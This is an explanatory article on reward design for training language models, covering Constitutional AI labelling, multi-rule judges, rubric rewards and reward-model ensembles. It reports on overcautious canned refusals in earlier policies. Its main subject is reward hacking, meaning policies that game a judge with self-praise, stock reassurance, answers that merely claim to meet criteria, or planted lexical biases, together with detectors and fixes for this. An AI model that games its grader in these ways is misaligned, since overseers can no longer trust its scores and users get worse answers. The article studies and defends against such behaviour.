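Constitutional AI started with a model that was trained only to be helpful and often gave harmful advice when asked. The model answered prompts written to provoke harmful replies, criticized each answer according to a principle, and rewrote it. In one example, the first answer recommended an app for breaking into a neighbor's wifi, and the revision advised against breaking in because it would invade the neighbor's privacy. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on these revisions produced the starting policy for reinforcement learning.

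The policy then wrote two replies to each of 182,831 such prompts. A labelling model read the conversation, one principle, and the replies marked (A) and (B). One principle was to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers turned the model's probabilities for "(A)" and "(B)" into a soft label, such as 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B.

The researchers trained a reward model on a mix of these labels and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The reward model's input does not include the principles.

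Crowdworkers rated the resulting policy as more harmless than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The older policy often answered sensitive questions with a canned refusal, because earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies. The new policy almost never did this. The comparison somewhat favored the new policy, since the researchers had told the crowdworkers to prefer an explanation to an evasive reply when both were equally harmless.

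### Scolding and stock reassurance

In one test prompt, the user asked whether white people are superior to other races. The overtrained policy correctly called the idea false and harmful. It then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are," and offered to listen. Nothing in the question suggested that the user was upset. Bai and colleagues report that overtrained policies could add this kind of boilerplate to most replies to provocative prompts, or be too harsh with the user.

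The principles may have encouraged both the reassurance and the lecturing. Under several of them, the feedback model had to choose the more cordial, friendly or thoughtful reply, and a reassuring sentence can make almost any reply look warmer. Under others, it had to choose the reply with more moral awareness, which a stern lecture may seem to show. The fine-tuning stage could also have made reassurance common before reinforcement learning began, since one of its principles was to reply as a caring friend or therapist would. The paper doesn't test these explanations.

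Measuring harmfulness alone would not reveal this problem. The researchers trained a separate model to predict how harmful people would find a reply, and the policy's predicted harmfulness kept falling during training. But a needless "you are valued" isn't harmful, so the policy could add it to every reply without getting a worse harmfulness score.

### Rewriting the principles and drawing them at random

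Bai and colleagues describe several changes that improved the replies, but they give no figures for the effect of any of them. The simplest was to rewrite the principles to steer the labelling model away from overreactive or accusatory replies, and they report that behavior seemed to improve. Three of the 16 principles used for labelling contain such wording, including one against replies that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". None of the 16 mentions stock phrases or unneeded reassurance, so the new wording addressed the scolding more directly than the boilerplate.

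Another change was to draw one of the 16 principles at random for each comparison instead of using the same one throughout. This should dilute the effect of a quirk in any one principle's wording. Suppose one principle makes the labelling model prefer replies with a certain phrase 90% of the time, while the other 15 leave that preference at 50%. If every label came from the faulty principle, the reward model would learn to score replies with the phrase about ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 points higher. With random draws, the average preference is (0.9 + 15 × 0.5)/16 = 0.525, and the advantage falls to about 0.1.

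Drawing principles at random can't remove a bias that they share. If all 16 principles lead to a 70% preference for a particular phrase, the average is still 70%. Shared biases are likely because most of the principles are slightly different wordings of an instruction to choose the less harmful or more ethical reply.

The researchers report that drawing from 16 principles made the reward model notably more robust, but again give no figures. They did measure the effect of the number of principles in the fine-tuning stage, and found that using more did not improve the harmlessness scores of the revised answers. They expected a longer list to produce more varied answers, but did not measure this.

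### Keeping the labelling model's uncertainty

A label of 0.70 contains more information than a verdict for A, because it also records the labelling model's uncertainty. Bai and colleagues found that these soft labels worked much better than hard labels, which turn every preference into 0 or 1. They gave no figures for this result, but they did find that the probabilities were fairly well calibrated on test comparisons with known answers. When the labelling model gave a probability of 0.70, it was right about 70% of the time.

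Reasoning before choosing made large labelling models more accurate on the test comparisons, but the written reasoning usually ended by naming the reply the model judged better. The model then gave that reply a probability near 1, even if the decision had been close. Sampling several chains of reasoning for each pair and averaging the resulting probabilities would make the labels reflect some of that uncertainty, but would take several times as much compute.

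The researchers instead clamped the probabilities, limiting them to a fixed range. A range of 20% to 80% improved the results slightly, and 40% to 60% improved them further. Without clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme responses. Here too, the paper describes the effects without reporting measurements.

### How 0.98 becomes 0.60

Suppose the labelling model reasons about two replies and gives A a probability of 0.98. Clamping changes the label to 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B. As in the method from Lee and colleagues, the reward model turns the difference between its scores, r_A − r_B, into p, its own probability that A is better. Its training loss is the cross-entropy:

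loss = −t · ln(p) − (1 − t) · ln(1 − p)

Here t is the label. The loss is lowest when p equals t, which happens when r_A − r_B = ln(t / (1 − t)).

| Label for A | Score difference that fits it best |
|---|---|
| 1 (hard label) | No limit |
| 0.98 | 3.89 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 |

Clamping therefore makes the target difference almost ten times smaller. It can also reverse the direction of an update. If the reward model already scores A 2 points above B, so that p is 0.88, a label of 0.98 would widen the difference, while a label of 0.60 would narrow it.

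The smaller difference also changes the policy less. With a KL penalty of strength β = 1, the ideal policy's odds of choosing A over B would be 49 times the starting policy's under the original label, but only 1.5 times under the clamped label. A weaker penalty increases both effects.

But clamping never changes which reply gets the higher label. If the labelling model favours a reply because of an empty reassurance, the reward model still learns to score that reply higher, though by a smaller margin. Clamping also gives a narrow preference of 0.61 and a near-certain one of 0.98 the same label.

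The paper's samples suggest that some of the habit remained. They come from a policy whose labelling model reasoned first, and the researchers used the 40–60% limits for their main results. When asked whether Asians can be trusted, this policy called the implied stereotypes "incredibly offensive", suggested therapy and ended with "I'm here to support you." The same offer appears in two of the other five printed replies to sensitive questions in that group, but it makes sense there because the user describes abuse.

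Bai and colleagues also proposed, as future work, regularly updating the reward model with new AI labels on the policy's latest replies. The new labels could then penalize a phrase once it became common, provided that one of the principles counted against it.

### Published principles and a hidden reward for goblins

Other developers have since adopted written principles. The Swiss AI Initiative aligned its Apertus model with principles derived from Swiss constitutional values, according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026). The same paper cites an experiment with Llama 3-8B as evidence that the synthetic data used in this kind of training can make smaller models collapse. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents on how their models should behave.

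A published document doesn't reveal every habit that training rewards. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains why the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI traced much of the habit to training for a "Nerdy" personality setting, in which it had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors about creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions.

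The metaphors also spread to responses outside that setting. According to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, OpenAI warned that later training can spread a rewarded habit, especially when developers reuse a model's outputs as training data. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training and picked up the habit too.

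OpenAI found that a reward signal used to train a personality setting scored answers with creature words above similar answers without them. This isn't direct evidence about grading against a constitution, but a developer using Constitutional AI could test for a similar bias by adding a stock reassurance to otherwise identical replies and checking whether their scores rise.

### Judging a rule alone and in a list

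Constitutional AI shows the labelling model one principle at a time. Checking an answer against a whole constitution at once would take less compute, but it can change the verdict on each rule. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues at Princeton University measured this effect in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026).

The researchers used a simplified version of OpenAI's Model Spec with 57 short rules, such as "Be warm" and "Do not encourage self-harm". Six judges, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemma-4-31B, assessed AI responses in 500 scenarios. Each judge first checked every rule in a separate call. It then received all 57 rules together and gave a verdict on each one, followed by an overall verdict. Verdicts could be yes, no or unsure, and the researchers ran every call five times.

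The rate of violations differed significantly between the two methods for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge. In almost all of these cases, the judge found fewer violations when it saw the full list. Many of the largest differences were on rules about style, such as being concise. But judges were also more lenient on some of the Model Spec's highest-ranked rules, including staying within an agreed scope of action and trying to prevent imminent harm.

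In one scenario, a parent asked for a simple answer on whether a 10-year-old could take melatonin. The response gave a typical dose and said that in the parent's place it would probably try melatonin for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given all 57 rules.

Liao and colleagues also compared each overall verdict with the one implied by the separate checks, where violating any one rule counts as violating the whole list. The two disagreed in roughly 10% to 30% of scenarios with two rules and 40% to 80% with all 57. The judges' overall verdicts almost always matched the individual verdicts they had given in the same call, so the disagreement came from how they applied each rule rather than how they combined the verdicts.

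A mismatch doesn't show which verdict is right, because the scenarios have no agreed answers. Separate checks can be too strict, and small errors add up over a long list. If a judge wrongly finds a violation in 2% of checks, and the errors are independent, 57 checks will flag 1 − 0.98⁵⁷, or 68%, of faultless answers. The researchers found that random variation between repeated calls explained little of the mismatch, but the judge could still be consistently too strict. In one separate check, Gemma decided that an answer failed to prevent imminent harm because it suggested gently touching the back of the throat with a toothbrush to trigger a gag reflex. When given the full list, Gemma accepted the same answer as help for someone who felt unreal.

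### Training the judge and rewriting the rules

Changing the prompt did not reliably reduce the mismatch. Compared with less structured prompts, requiring a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict reduced the mismatch for three judges but increased it for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer-30B. Restoring the Model Spec's ranking of rules improved results for three judges, worsened them for two and did not significantly change them for one.

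Training Gemma helped more. Liao and colleagues used GRPO to reward it when its overall verdict matched the one implied by the original model's separate checks. On new scenarios, the mismatch fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The trained judge changed 36.4% of its overall verdicts but only 3.7% of its verdicts on single rules, so it didn't reach agreement by loosening the separate checks. They note that they could equally have trained the separate checks to match the overall verdict. The training makes a judge more consistent, but the developer still has to decide which reading of the rules is correct.

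Revising the rules helped without any change to the judge. In an automated process called RuleForge, one model rewrote the rules to make them less ambiguous while another searched for scenarios that were still unclear. The two best revisions, which both added explicit priorities and exemptions, made 17.8% and 21.4% of new scenarios consistent but made about 4% inconsistent. The researchers advise people to check such revisions, since a clearer rule may no longer mean what its author intended.

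### Checking principles singly or together

In RLAIF, a more lenient judge can give a policy more violations to exploit, so a rule that forbids something outright is a good candidate for a separate check. Liao and colleagues cite another benchmark, RubricEval, on which judges assessed criteria better in separate calls than in a single call. The main obstacle is the number of calls. Checking 256 answers against 57 rules separately takes 14,592 calls per training step, compared with 256 when each call covers the whole list.

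Constitutional AI draws one principle per comparison, which avoids that drawback but doesn't teach the reward model how to settle conflicts between principles. In a blog post about the study, Liao and colleagues argue that rewarding models on one rule at a time partly explains why models apply long lists of rules inconsistently. They did not test this explanation or whether a more consistent judge trains a better policy.

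The results may also apply less to comparisons between two replies. If a longer list of principles makes a judge equally lenient towards both, its preference may stay the same. When a judge grades one answer at a time, the same leniency can pass an answer that should fail. Before training, a developer could measure the effect by running the judge on a sample of the policy's answers, once with the full list and once with each rule separately, and then keep separate checks for important rules where the verdicts differ.

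## Rubrics as rewards

A rubric lists criteria for a single prompt, whereas a constitution applies the same principles to every prompt. Usually, a language model writes the rubric before training, and a judge then marks each criterion as met or not met by the answer. The reward is a weighted average, as in ZYN, and equals the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this reward to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on questions about medicine and science. It gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfall criteria, which are about avoiding a particular mistake, had a weight of 0.9.

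### An answer that claims to meet its criteria

Suppose a user asks whether to repair or replace a leaking ten-year-old washing machine, and a lenient judge grades two answers against a rubric with four criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Ordinary answer | Answer that only claims to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the costs of repair and replacement | 1.0 | Met | Marked as met |
| Gives a clear recommendation | 1.0 | Met | Marked as met |
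| Considers the machine's age | 0.7 | Met | Marked as met |
| Identifies the likely cause of the leak | 0.7 | Not met | Marked as met |
| Reward | | 2.7 / 3.4 = 0.79 | 3.4 / 3.4 = 1.00 |

The second answer reads, in full: "This answer compares the costs of repair and replacement, considers the machine's age, identifies the likely cause of the leak and gives a clear recommendation." It contains no costs, no cause and no recommendation, so a careful judge would give it zero. But if the lenient judge scores it alongside seven ordinary answers, GRPO reinforces it as strongly as it would reinforce the only accepted answer in a group.

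More specific criteria make this trick harder. If the last criterion required the answer to name a worn door seal, the claim would fail because it never mentions a seal. One of Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics, for example, requires the answer to recommend about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours. *QUBRIC* (2026) similarly instructs its rubric-writing model to put every detail the judge needs into the criterion.

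### The case for narrow checks

When a judge gives one overall score, a bias toward length, confidence or tidy formatting can affect the whole score. A narrow criterion, such as whether the answer states the dose, leaves less room for this bias. If bias does change the verdict on one criterion, the score changes by no more than that criterion's weight. A developer can also see which criteria a policy has started to meet, and can use a program to check some of them, which keeps the judge's bias out of those verdicts.

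Gunjal and colleagues tested part of this argument on about 3,000 pairs of medical answers. Each pair contained an answer approved by a practitioner and a deliberately altered version of it. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often when they had the rubric, and small judges improved most, so a rubric partly makes up for a weak judge. Policies trained with judges of different sizes scored 0.250 to 0.279 when the judges had rubrics and 0.220 to 0.254 when they didn't.

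The accuracy test is static, though, and its altered answers came from the researchers rather than from a policy optimizing for reward. The argument also assumes that the judge checks exactly what each criterion states and that the criteria cover everything that matters. Later experiments found problems with both assumptions.

### Results against a single overall score

In their main comparison, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Compared with training on the judge's overall rating, training on rubrics gave relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Using the same general criteria for every prompt, an approach closer to ZYN's fixed questions, did worse than using rubrics written for each prompt.

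A further experiment used HealthBench prompts for both training and testing, and shows where the gain came from:

| What the judge had when it gave its rating | Policy's HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

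Giving the judge either a reference answer or a rubric added about eight points, and giving it a rubric based on a reference added twelve. But in all the rubric runs in this table, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. This method also did best overall in the main comparison, ahead of the weighted sum. The results support giving the judge more information about a good answer, but they are weaker evidence for splitting the verdict into narrow checks.

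GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, which could make the gain look larger than it was. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same family as the training judge accepted answers that a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rejected on nearly half of the physicians' criteria after training, up from about a quarter before. The GPQA gain avoids this problem because the questions have known answers.

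Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues compared more kinds of feedback in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, scored each answer from 0 to 100 on each checklist item 25 times, and they averaged the scores. Where a program could check an item exactly, they averaged the program's result with the judge's score. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

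| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| One overall score from the judge | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| Judge's scores on four fixed qualities | 74.6 | 80.0 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 |

Both benchmarks test how well a model follows instructions. Checklists were the only feedback that improved the policy on all five benchmarks in the study, although the Skywork reward model did much better on AlpacaEval. Programs grade IFEval, so fooling a judge can't explain the gain there. But the policy learned from a fixed set of pairs written before training, and the judge never scored its new answers, so the policy had little chance to search for the judge's mistakes.

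Rubrics can also supplement rewards from exact checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes training that used exact checks for problems with known answers and rubrics for open-ended questions, and did better than training with either reward alone.

### Criteria written by contrasting two answers

A model that writes a rubric from the prompt alone may just restate the user's request. Several methods therefore show the model a better and a worse answer and ask for criteria that separate them. *OpenRubrics* (2025) uses answers that people preferred or rejected. It then gives the rubric to a judge and keeps it only if the judge's choices match the human labels. *CDRRM* (2026) summarizes the two answers, writes a short rubric that explains the difference, and applies a similar filter.

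This filter only checks whether a rubric ranks two existing answers in the same order as the labels, so it doesn't test for reward hacking. If neither answer contains self-praise, a rubric can agree perfectly with the labels without having any criterion that penalizes self-praise. The policy could then learn to praise its own answers during training, and the rubric would not penalize it.

*QUBRIC* bases its rubrics more directly on the policy's own mistakes by contrasting a stronger model's answer with one from the policy. Viswanathan and colleagues had smaller models write answers of varying quality and asked a larger model to list the ways an answer could fail. In a manual comparison on 50 instructions, they preferred these checklists 56% of the time and checklists written from the instruction alone 38% of the time. Training on these checklists also produced better policies. These gains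 are in rubric quality and benchmark scores, neither of which measures whether a policy hacked its judge less.

*C2* (2026) trains a judge on contrasting examples of helpful and misleading rubrics. The judge must label a rubric before using it, and if the label is "misleading", it grades without the rubric. This protects against a bad rubric, but an answer can still exploit a rubric that the judge considers helpful. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before reinforcement learning begins, and its stated aim is to complement defences that act during training.

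### Judge errors and missing criteria

A policy can raise its rubric score in two ways without writing better answers. It can get the judge to mark an unmet criterion as met, or meet every criterion while getting worse at something the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured these separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

To measure judge errors, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they calculated the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that a three-judge panel unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical prompts and between 19% and 28% on science prompts.

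The researchers then sorted 53,447 of these errors. In about a third, the criterion had two parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only one. In another 18%, the judge inferred a required claim that the answer never stated. In others, the answer was on topic but didn't make the required point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was almost the same and barely changed during training. Splitting compound criteria could remove many of these errors, but not those in which the judge infers a missing claim.

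Mahmoud and colleagues looked for criteria missing from the rubric by comparing answers from the medical policy trained with the stronger judge to those from the untrained model. Panel judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not.

One likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward adding things. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that required an answer to include something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% was on avoiding or verifying something. During training, the share of the first kind that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the others it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers also became longer and contained more false claims. The researchers didn't test whether a different balance of criteria would have prevented this.

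Contrastive rubrics may have the same imbalance, since *QUBRIC*'s instructions focus largely on what the better answer contains. Adding pitfalls may not be enough. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing pitfalls from their rubrics left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. They suggest that it is difficult for a model writing pitfalls in advance to predict which mistakes the policy will make.

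### Planting known biases in a judge

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore planted one known bias at a time in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They call their test environment CHERRL. It adds a bonus to an ordinary rubric score:

training reward = rubric score + α × bonus

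The bonus is 1 if a second judge finds the chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The main runs used α = 0.5, with Qwen3-4B as the policy and Qwen3.5-27B as both judges. Because the researchers recorded the rubric score separately, they could see whether a rising reward came from better answers or from the bonus.

They planted four biases:

- lexical bias, which favors particular words, such as "empower", or a closing phrase such as "feel free";
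- tone bias, which favors blessings and similar warm phrases;
- format bias, which favors a fixed structure, such as exactly three sections; and
- self-praise bias, which favors answers that commend themselves.

The researchers tested each bias on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a dataset of instructions. The policy exploited the planted bias in six of the eight runs, all except tone bias on VerInstruct and format bias on HealthBench. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the policy rarely produced those features on those tasks. This would fit the finding by Lyu and colleagues that how often the policy produces a pattern matters as well as the judge's error.

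Self-praise, the trick illustrated by the washing-machine example, did the most damage. On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, training on VerInstruct raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3 without a planted bias and lowered it to 23.7 with self-praise. Yet on Arena-Hard, where another model judges the answers, the self-praising VerInstruct policy scored slightly higher than the one trained without a planted bias (10.5 against 8.5).

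The ordinary rubric score also comes from a judge, so it could contain biases that the researchers didn't plant. Two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### What made hacking start sooner

Wang, Hao and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first step at which two signals both exceed their thresholds. One is the average gap between the training reward and the rubric score. With a bonus of 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means a fifth of the answers receive the bonus. The other is the share of top-scoring answers that show the planted feature, counted with simple text rules. They smoothed both signals over five steps and tried 12 pairs of thresholds, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and shares from 15% to 30%. They took the most common result as the onset and the earliest and latest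 results as its range.

They then checked whether the feature had been associated with good answers early in training. For the first 60 steps, they calculated an odds ratio, which is the odds that a successful answer contained the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers. If 10% of successful answers and 18% of unsuccessful ones contained self-praise, the ratio would be (0.10/0.90) / (0.18/0.82), or about 0.5.

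| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 1.09 | Step 116 (115–161) |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | Step 301 (301–443) |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 (478–492) |
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | Step 68 (68–79) |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 0.91 | Step 91 (91–95) |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 (460–466) |

Within each task, hacking began sooner when the odds ratio was higher. A plausible explanation is that the ordinary rubric score already reinforces features that often appear in good answers, so they become common and earn the bonus more often. Features that tend to appear in bad answers would take longer to become common because the rubric score discourages them.

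A larger bonus also made hacking start earlier. Lexical bias on HealthBench took hold at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. Wang, Hao and colleagues conclude that the link with the odds ratio holds at every bonus size, but their figures for the two settings they repeated don't support this. With bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, lexical bias on HealthBench had a lower odds ratio than format bias on VerInstruct but took hold more than 180 steps earlier. The tasks differ, so this doesn't refute the link within one task. The evidence for that link is three runs on each dataset.

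Once hacking began, its speed depended more on how easily the policy could produce the feature. In five of the six runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The exception was format bias on VerInstruct, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% whatever the size of the bonus. When asked directly for each feature, the untrained policy produced the favored words 100% of the time, the tone 99%, self-praise 95% and the format only 66%.

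### Detecting the onset

A developer with a real judge can't see a planted bonus, so Wang, Hao and colleagues also built a language-model agent that detects shortcuts from ordinary training logs. It sees the prompts, answers, rubrics and overall rewards. It samples answers from across the run, guesses at a shortcut, counts how often that shortcut appears, and narrows down the step where it became common.

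The researchers compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and with a simpler monitor that checked three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The table shows the total number of steps between each detector's estimates and the onsets.

| Detector | Total error in steps | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 0 of 6 |
| Specialized agent with Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 0 of 6 |
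| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 269 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 274 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku | 420 | 0 of 6 |
| Simple monitor | 217 on three runs | 3 of 6 |

The best detector was off by an average of 20 steps. Format bias accounted for 82 of the 120 steps of total error, but it emerged so gradually that the detector's estimate was still within the onset range. With the same underlying model, the specialized procedure was more accurate than Claude Code. The simple monitor missed all three HealthBench runs. It never compared answers with earlier ones, which is the only way to see that a polite closing line is suspicious. Giving it the rewards didn't help.

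All six test runs contained hacking, so they don't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm. The detector could also inspect the whole run, including steps long after the hacking began. That works for choosing an earlier checkpoint afterwards, but a detector used during training would have less evidence.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for when to stop training that needs no outside judge. They sample ten answers from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then compare the log probabilities the policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The average difference per token shows how far the policy has learned to write as if it could see the rubric. In their four main runs, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward and peaked within 100 steps of it. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the training reward kept rising almost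 to the end, so it didn't indicate when to stop.

But this signal can't reveal a missing criterion. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the signal kept improving until the last checkpoint, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. Neither method changes what the reward reinforces, so a developer who stops training in time still has to fix the reward before continuing.

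### Changing the rubric during training

One possible fix is to revise the rubric when a hack appears. *CARE* (2026) compares the policy's answers with anchor answers of known quality. If an answer gets about the same rubric score as an anchor but is much worse, either a criterion has a loophole or the rubric has no criterion for the problem. *AMARIS* (2026) gives a language model the current rubric, a record of earlier revisions and a report on recent training. When the report describes a hack, the model must rewrite the exploited wording and add a penalty. If the record shows that the hack has appeared before, the new penalty must be stronger than the last.

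The two criteria that He and colleagues added are evidence for revising rubrics, but the policy can still find another hack after a revision, as Lyu and colleagues saw when they blocked patterns by rule. A fair test of revised rubrics would therefore track overall quality as well as the hack that prompted the revision. A researcher could run such a test in CHERRL by planting two biases, removing the first when the policy exploits it, and checking whether the policy then exploits the second. Wang, Hao and colleagues planted only one bias per run.

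*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) kept the rubric's wording but varied which criteria counted. Each training step ignored a random 30% or 50% of a prompt's criteria, dropping the same ones for every answer in a group. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time.

This makes rewards for single tricks noisier than rewards for broad improvement. Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of counting, both answers lead by an average of 2 points. But the first answer's lead is either 0 or 4, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why the method might work, not an established cause.

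GPT-4o-mini was the judge for training Qwen3-8B, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the gold-standard judge. The last column of the table shows the share of criteria that the training judge accepted and the gold judge rejected.

| Task | Criteria ignored | Peak gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 | Wrongly accepted criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% |
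| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Without dropout, the policy's late answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every late science answer ran to the length limit. With dropout, the answers stayed more varied, and the largest gains were on criteria that required real content, such as comparing findings. This suggests dropout suppressed some degenerate output without merely replacing it with another kind. But it didn't stop the hacking, since the gold score on science prompts still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Each condition had only one run.

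Dropping criteria at random works less well if a rubric states the same requirement twice. A 50% dropout rate removes both copies only 25% of the time, and the policy can still earn the reward the rest of the time. When Yang and colleagues grouped similar criteria and dropped them together, the gold score improved further on both tasks and at all three model sizes they tested.

They also tried giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers in a group. This lowered the average medical gold score to 27.0, compared with 28.2 for the unchanged rubric. A criterion that the model has just started to exploit in a few answers also separates the group well, so the extra weight may have rewarded the exploit.

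Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak and hardly raised the peak. A developer who could reliably find the best checkpoint would lose only 0.3 points on medicine and 2.3 on science by training without dropout. Dropout is more useful to a developer who can't afford frequent checks by a strong judge, which in this experiment cost at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge.

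## Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models trained on the same preferences, whereas rubric dropout varies the criteria and keeps one judge. The models should agree on answers that resemble their training data. That data doesn't determine how to score unusual answers, so the models extrapolate differently and their scores spread out. A wide spread can therefore be a sign that the policy is producing text the models can't grade reliably.

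Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, checked this premise by training 25 reward models for each task and model size. On ordinary test pairs of summaries, the 3-billion-parameter models were almost equally accurate, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8. But when each model chose the best of 16 new summaries, two models built on different pretrained networks made the same choice only 40% of the time. The models' rankings of the policy's answers also agreed less as reinforcement learning went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

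### Three ways to combine scores

Coste and colleagues compared three rules for turning the scores r₁ to r_k into one reward:

- the mean, (r₁ + … + r_k) / k;
- the minimum, which is the lowest of the k scores; and
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose three reward models grade answers to the same question. An honest answer scores 6, 6 and 5. A bad answer padded with compliments scores 9, 2 and 3 because only the first model overrates compliments. The table uses λ = 0.5 and adds two other bad answers.

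| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 6, 6, 5 | 5.67 | 5 | 5.56 |
| Bad, one model fooled | 9, 2, 3 | 4.67 | 2 | −0.11 |
| Bad, one model fooled more badly | 13, 2, 3 | 6.00 | 2 | −6.33 |
| Bad, all models fooled | 9, 8, 9 | 8.67 | 8 | 8.56 |

A policy trained on the first model alone would learn to write the answer scored 9, 2 and 3, while the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all rank the honest answer higher. If the policy finds text that the first model scores at 13, the mean fails because one large error can outweigh two accurate scores. The minimum and the variance penalty still rank the honest answer higher. When compliments raise all three models' scores, to 9, 8 and 9, every rule ranks the bad answer higher. The variance penalty doesn't help because these scores are as close together as the honest answer's 6, 6 and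 5.

The conservative rules can also penalize good answers. An excellent but unusual answer that scores 9, 9 and 4 has a higher mean (7.33) than the honest answer, but ranks below it under both the minimum and the variance penalty.

Taking the minimum also requires the models to use the same scale, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. A reward model learns only from the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt would leave its training loss unchanged. If one model scored all answers to a prompt 10 points lower than the others did, the minimum would always be that model's score, and the other models would have no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

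### Conservative ensembles with synthetic labels

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the gold standard. A policy with 1.4 billion parameters generated two answers to each of about 46,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled the better one. People often disagree about such comparisons, so the researchers also made a noisy version of the data by flipping 25% of the labels.

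Each ensemble had five reward models, usually with 44 million parameters each. The models started from the same pretrained network and were trained on the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples.

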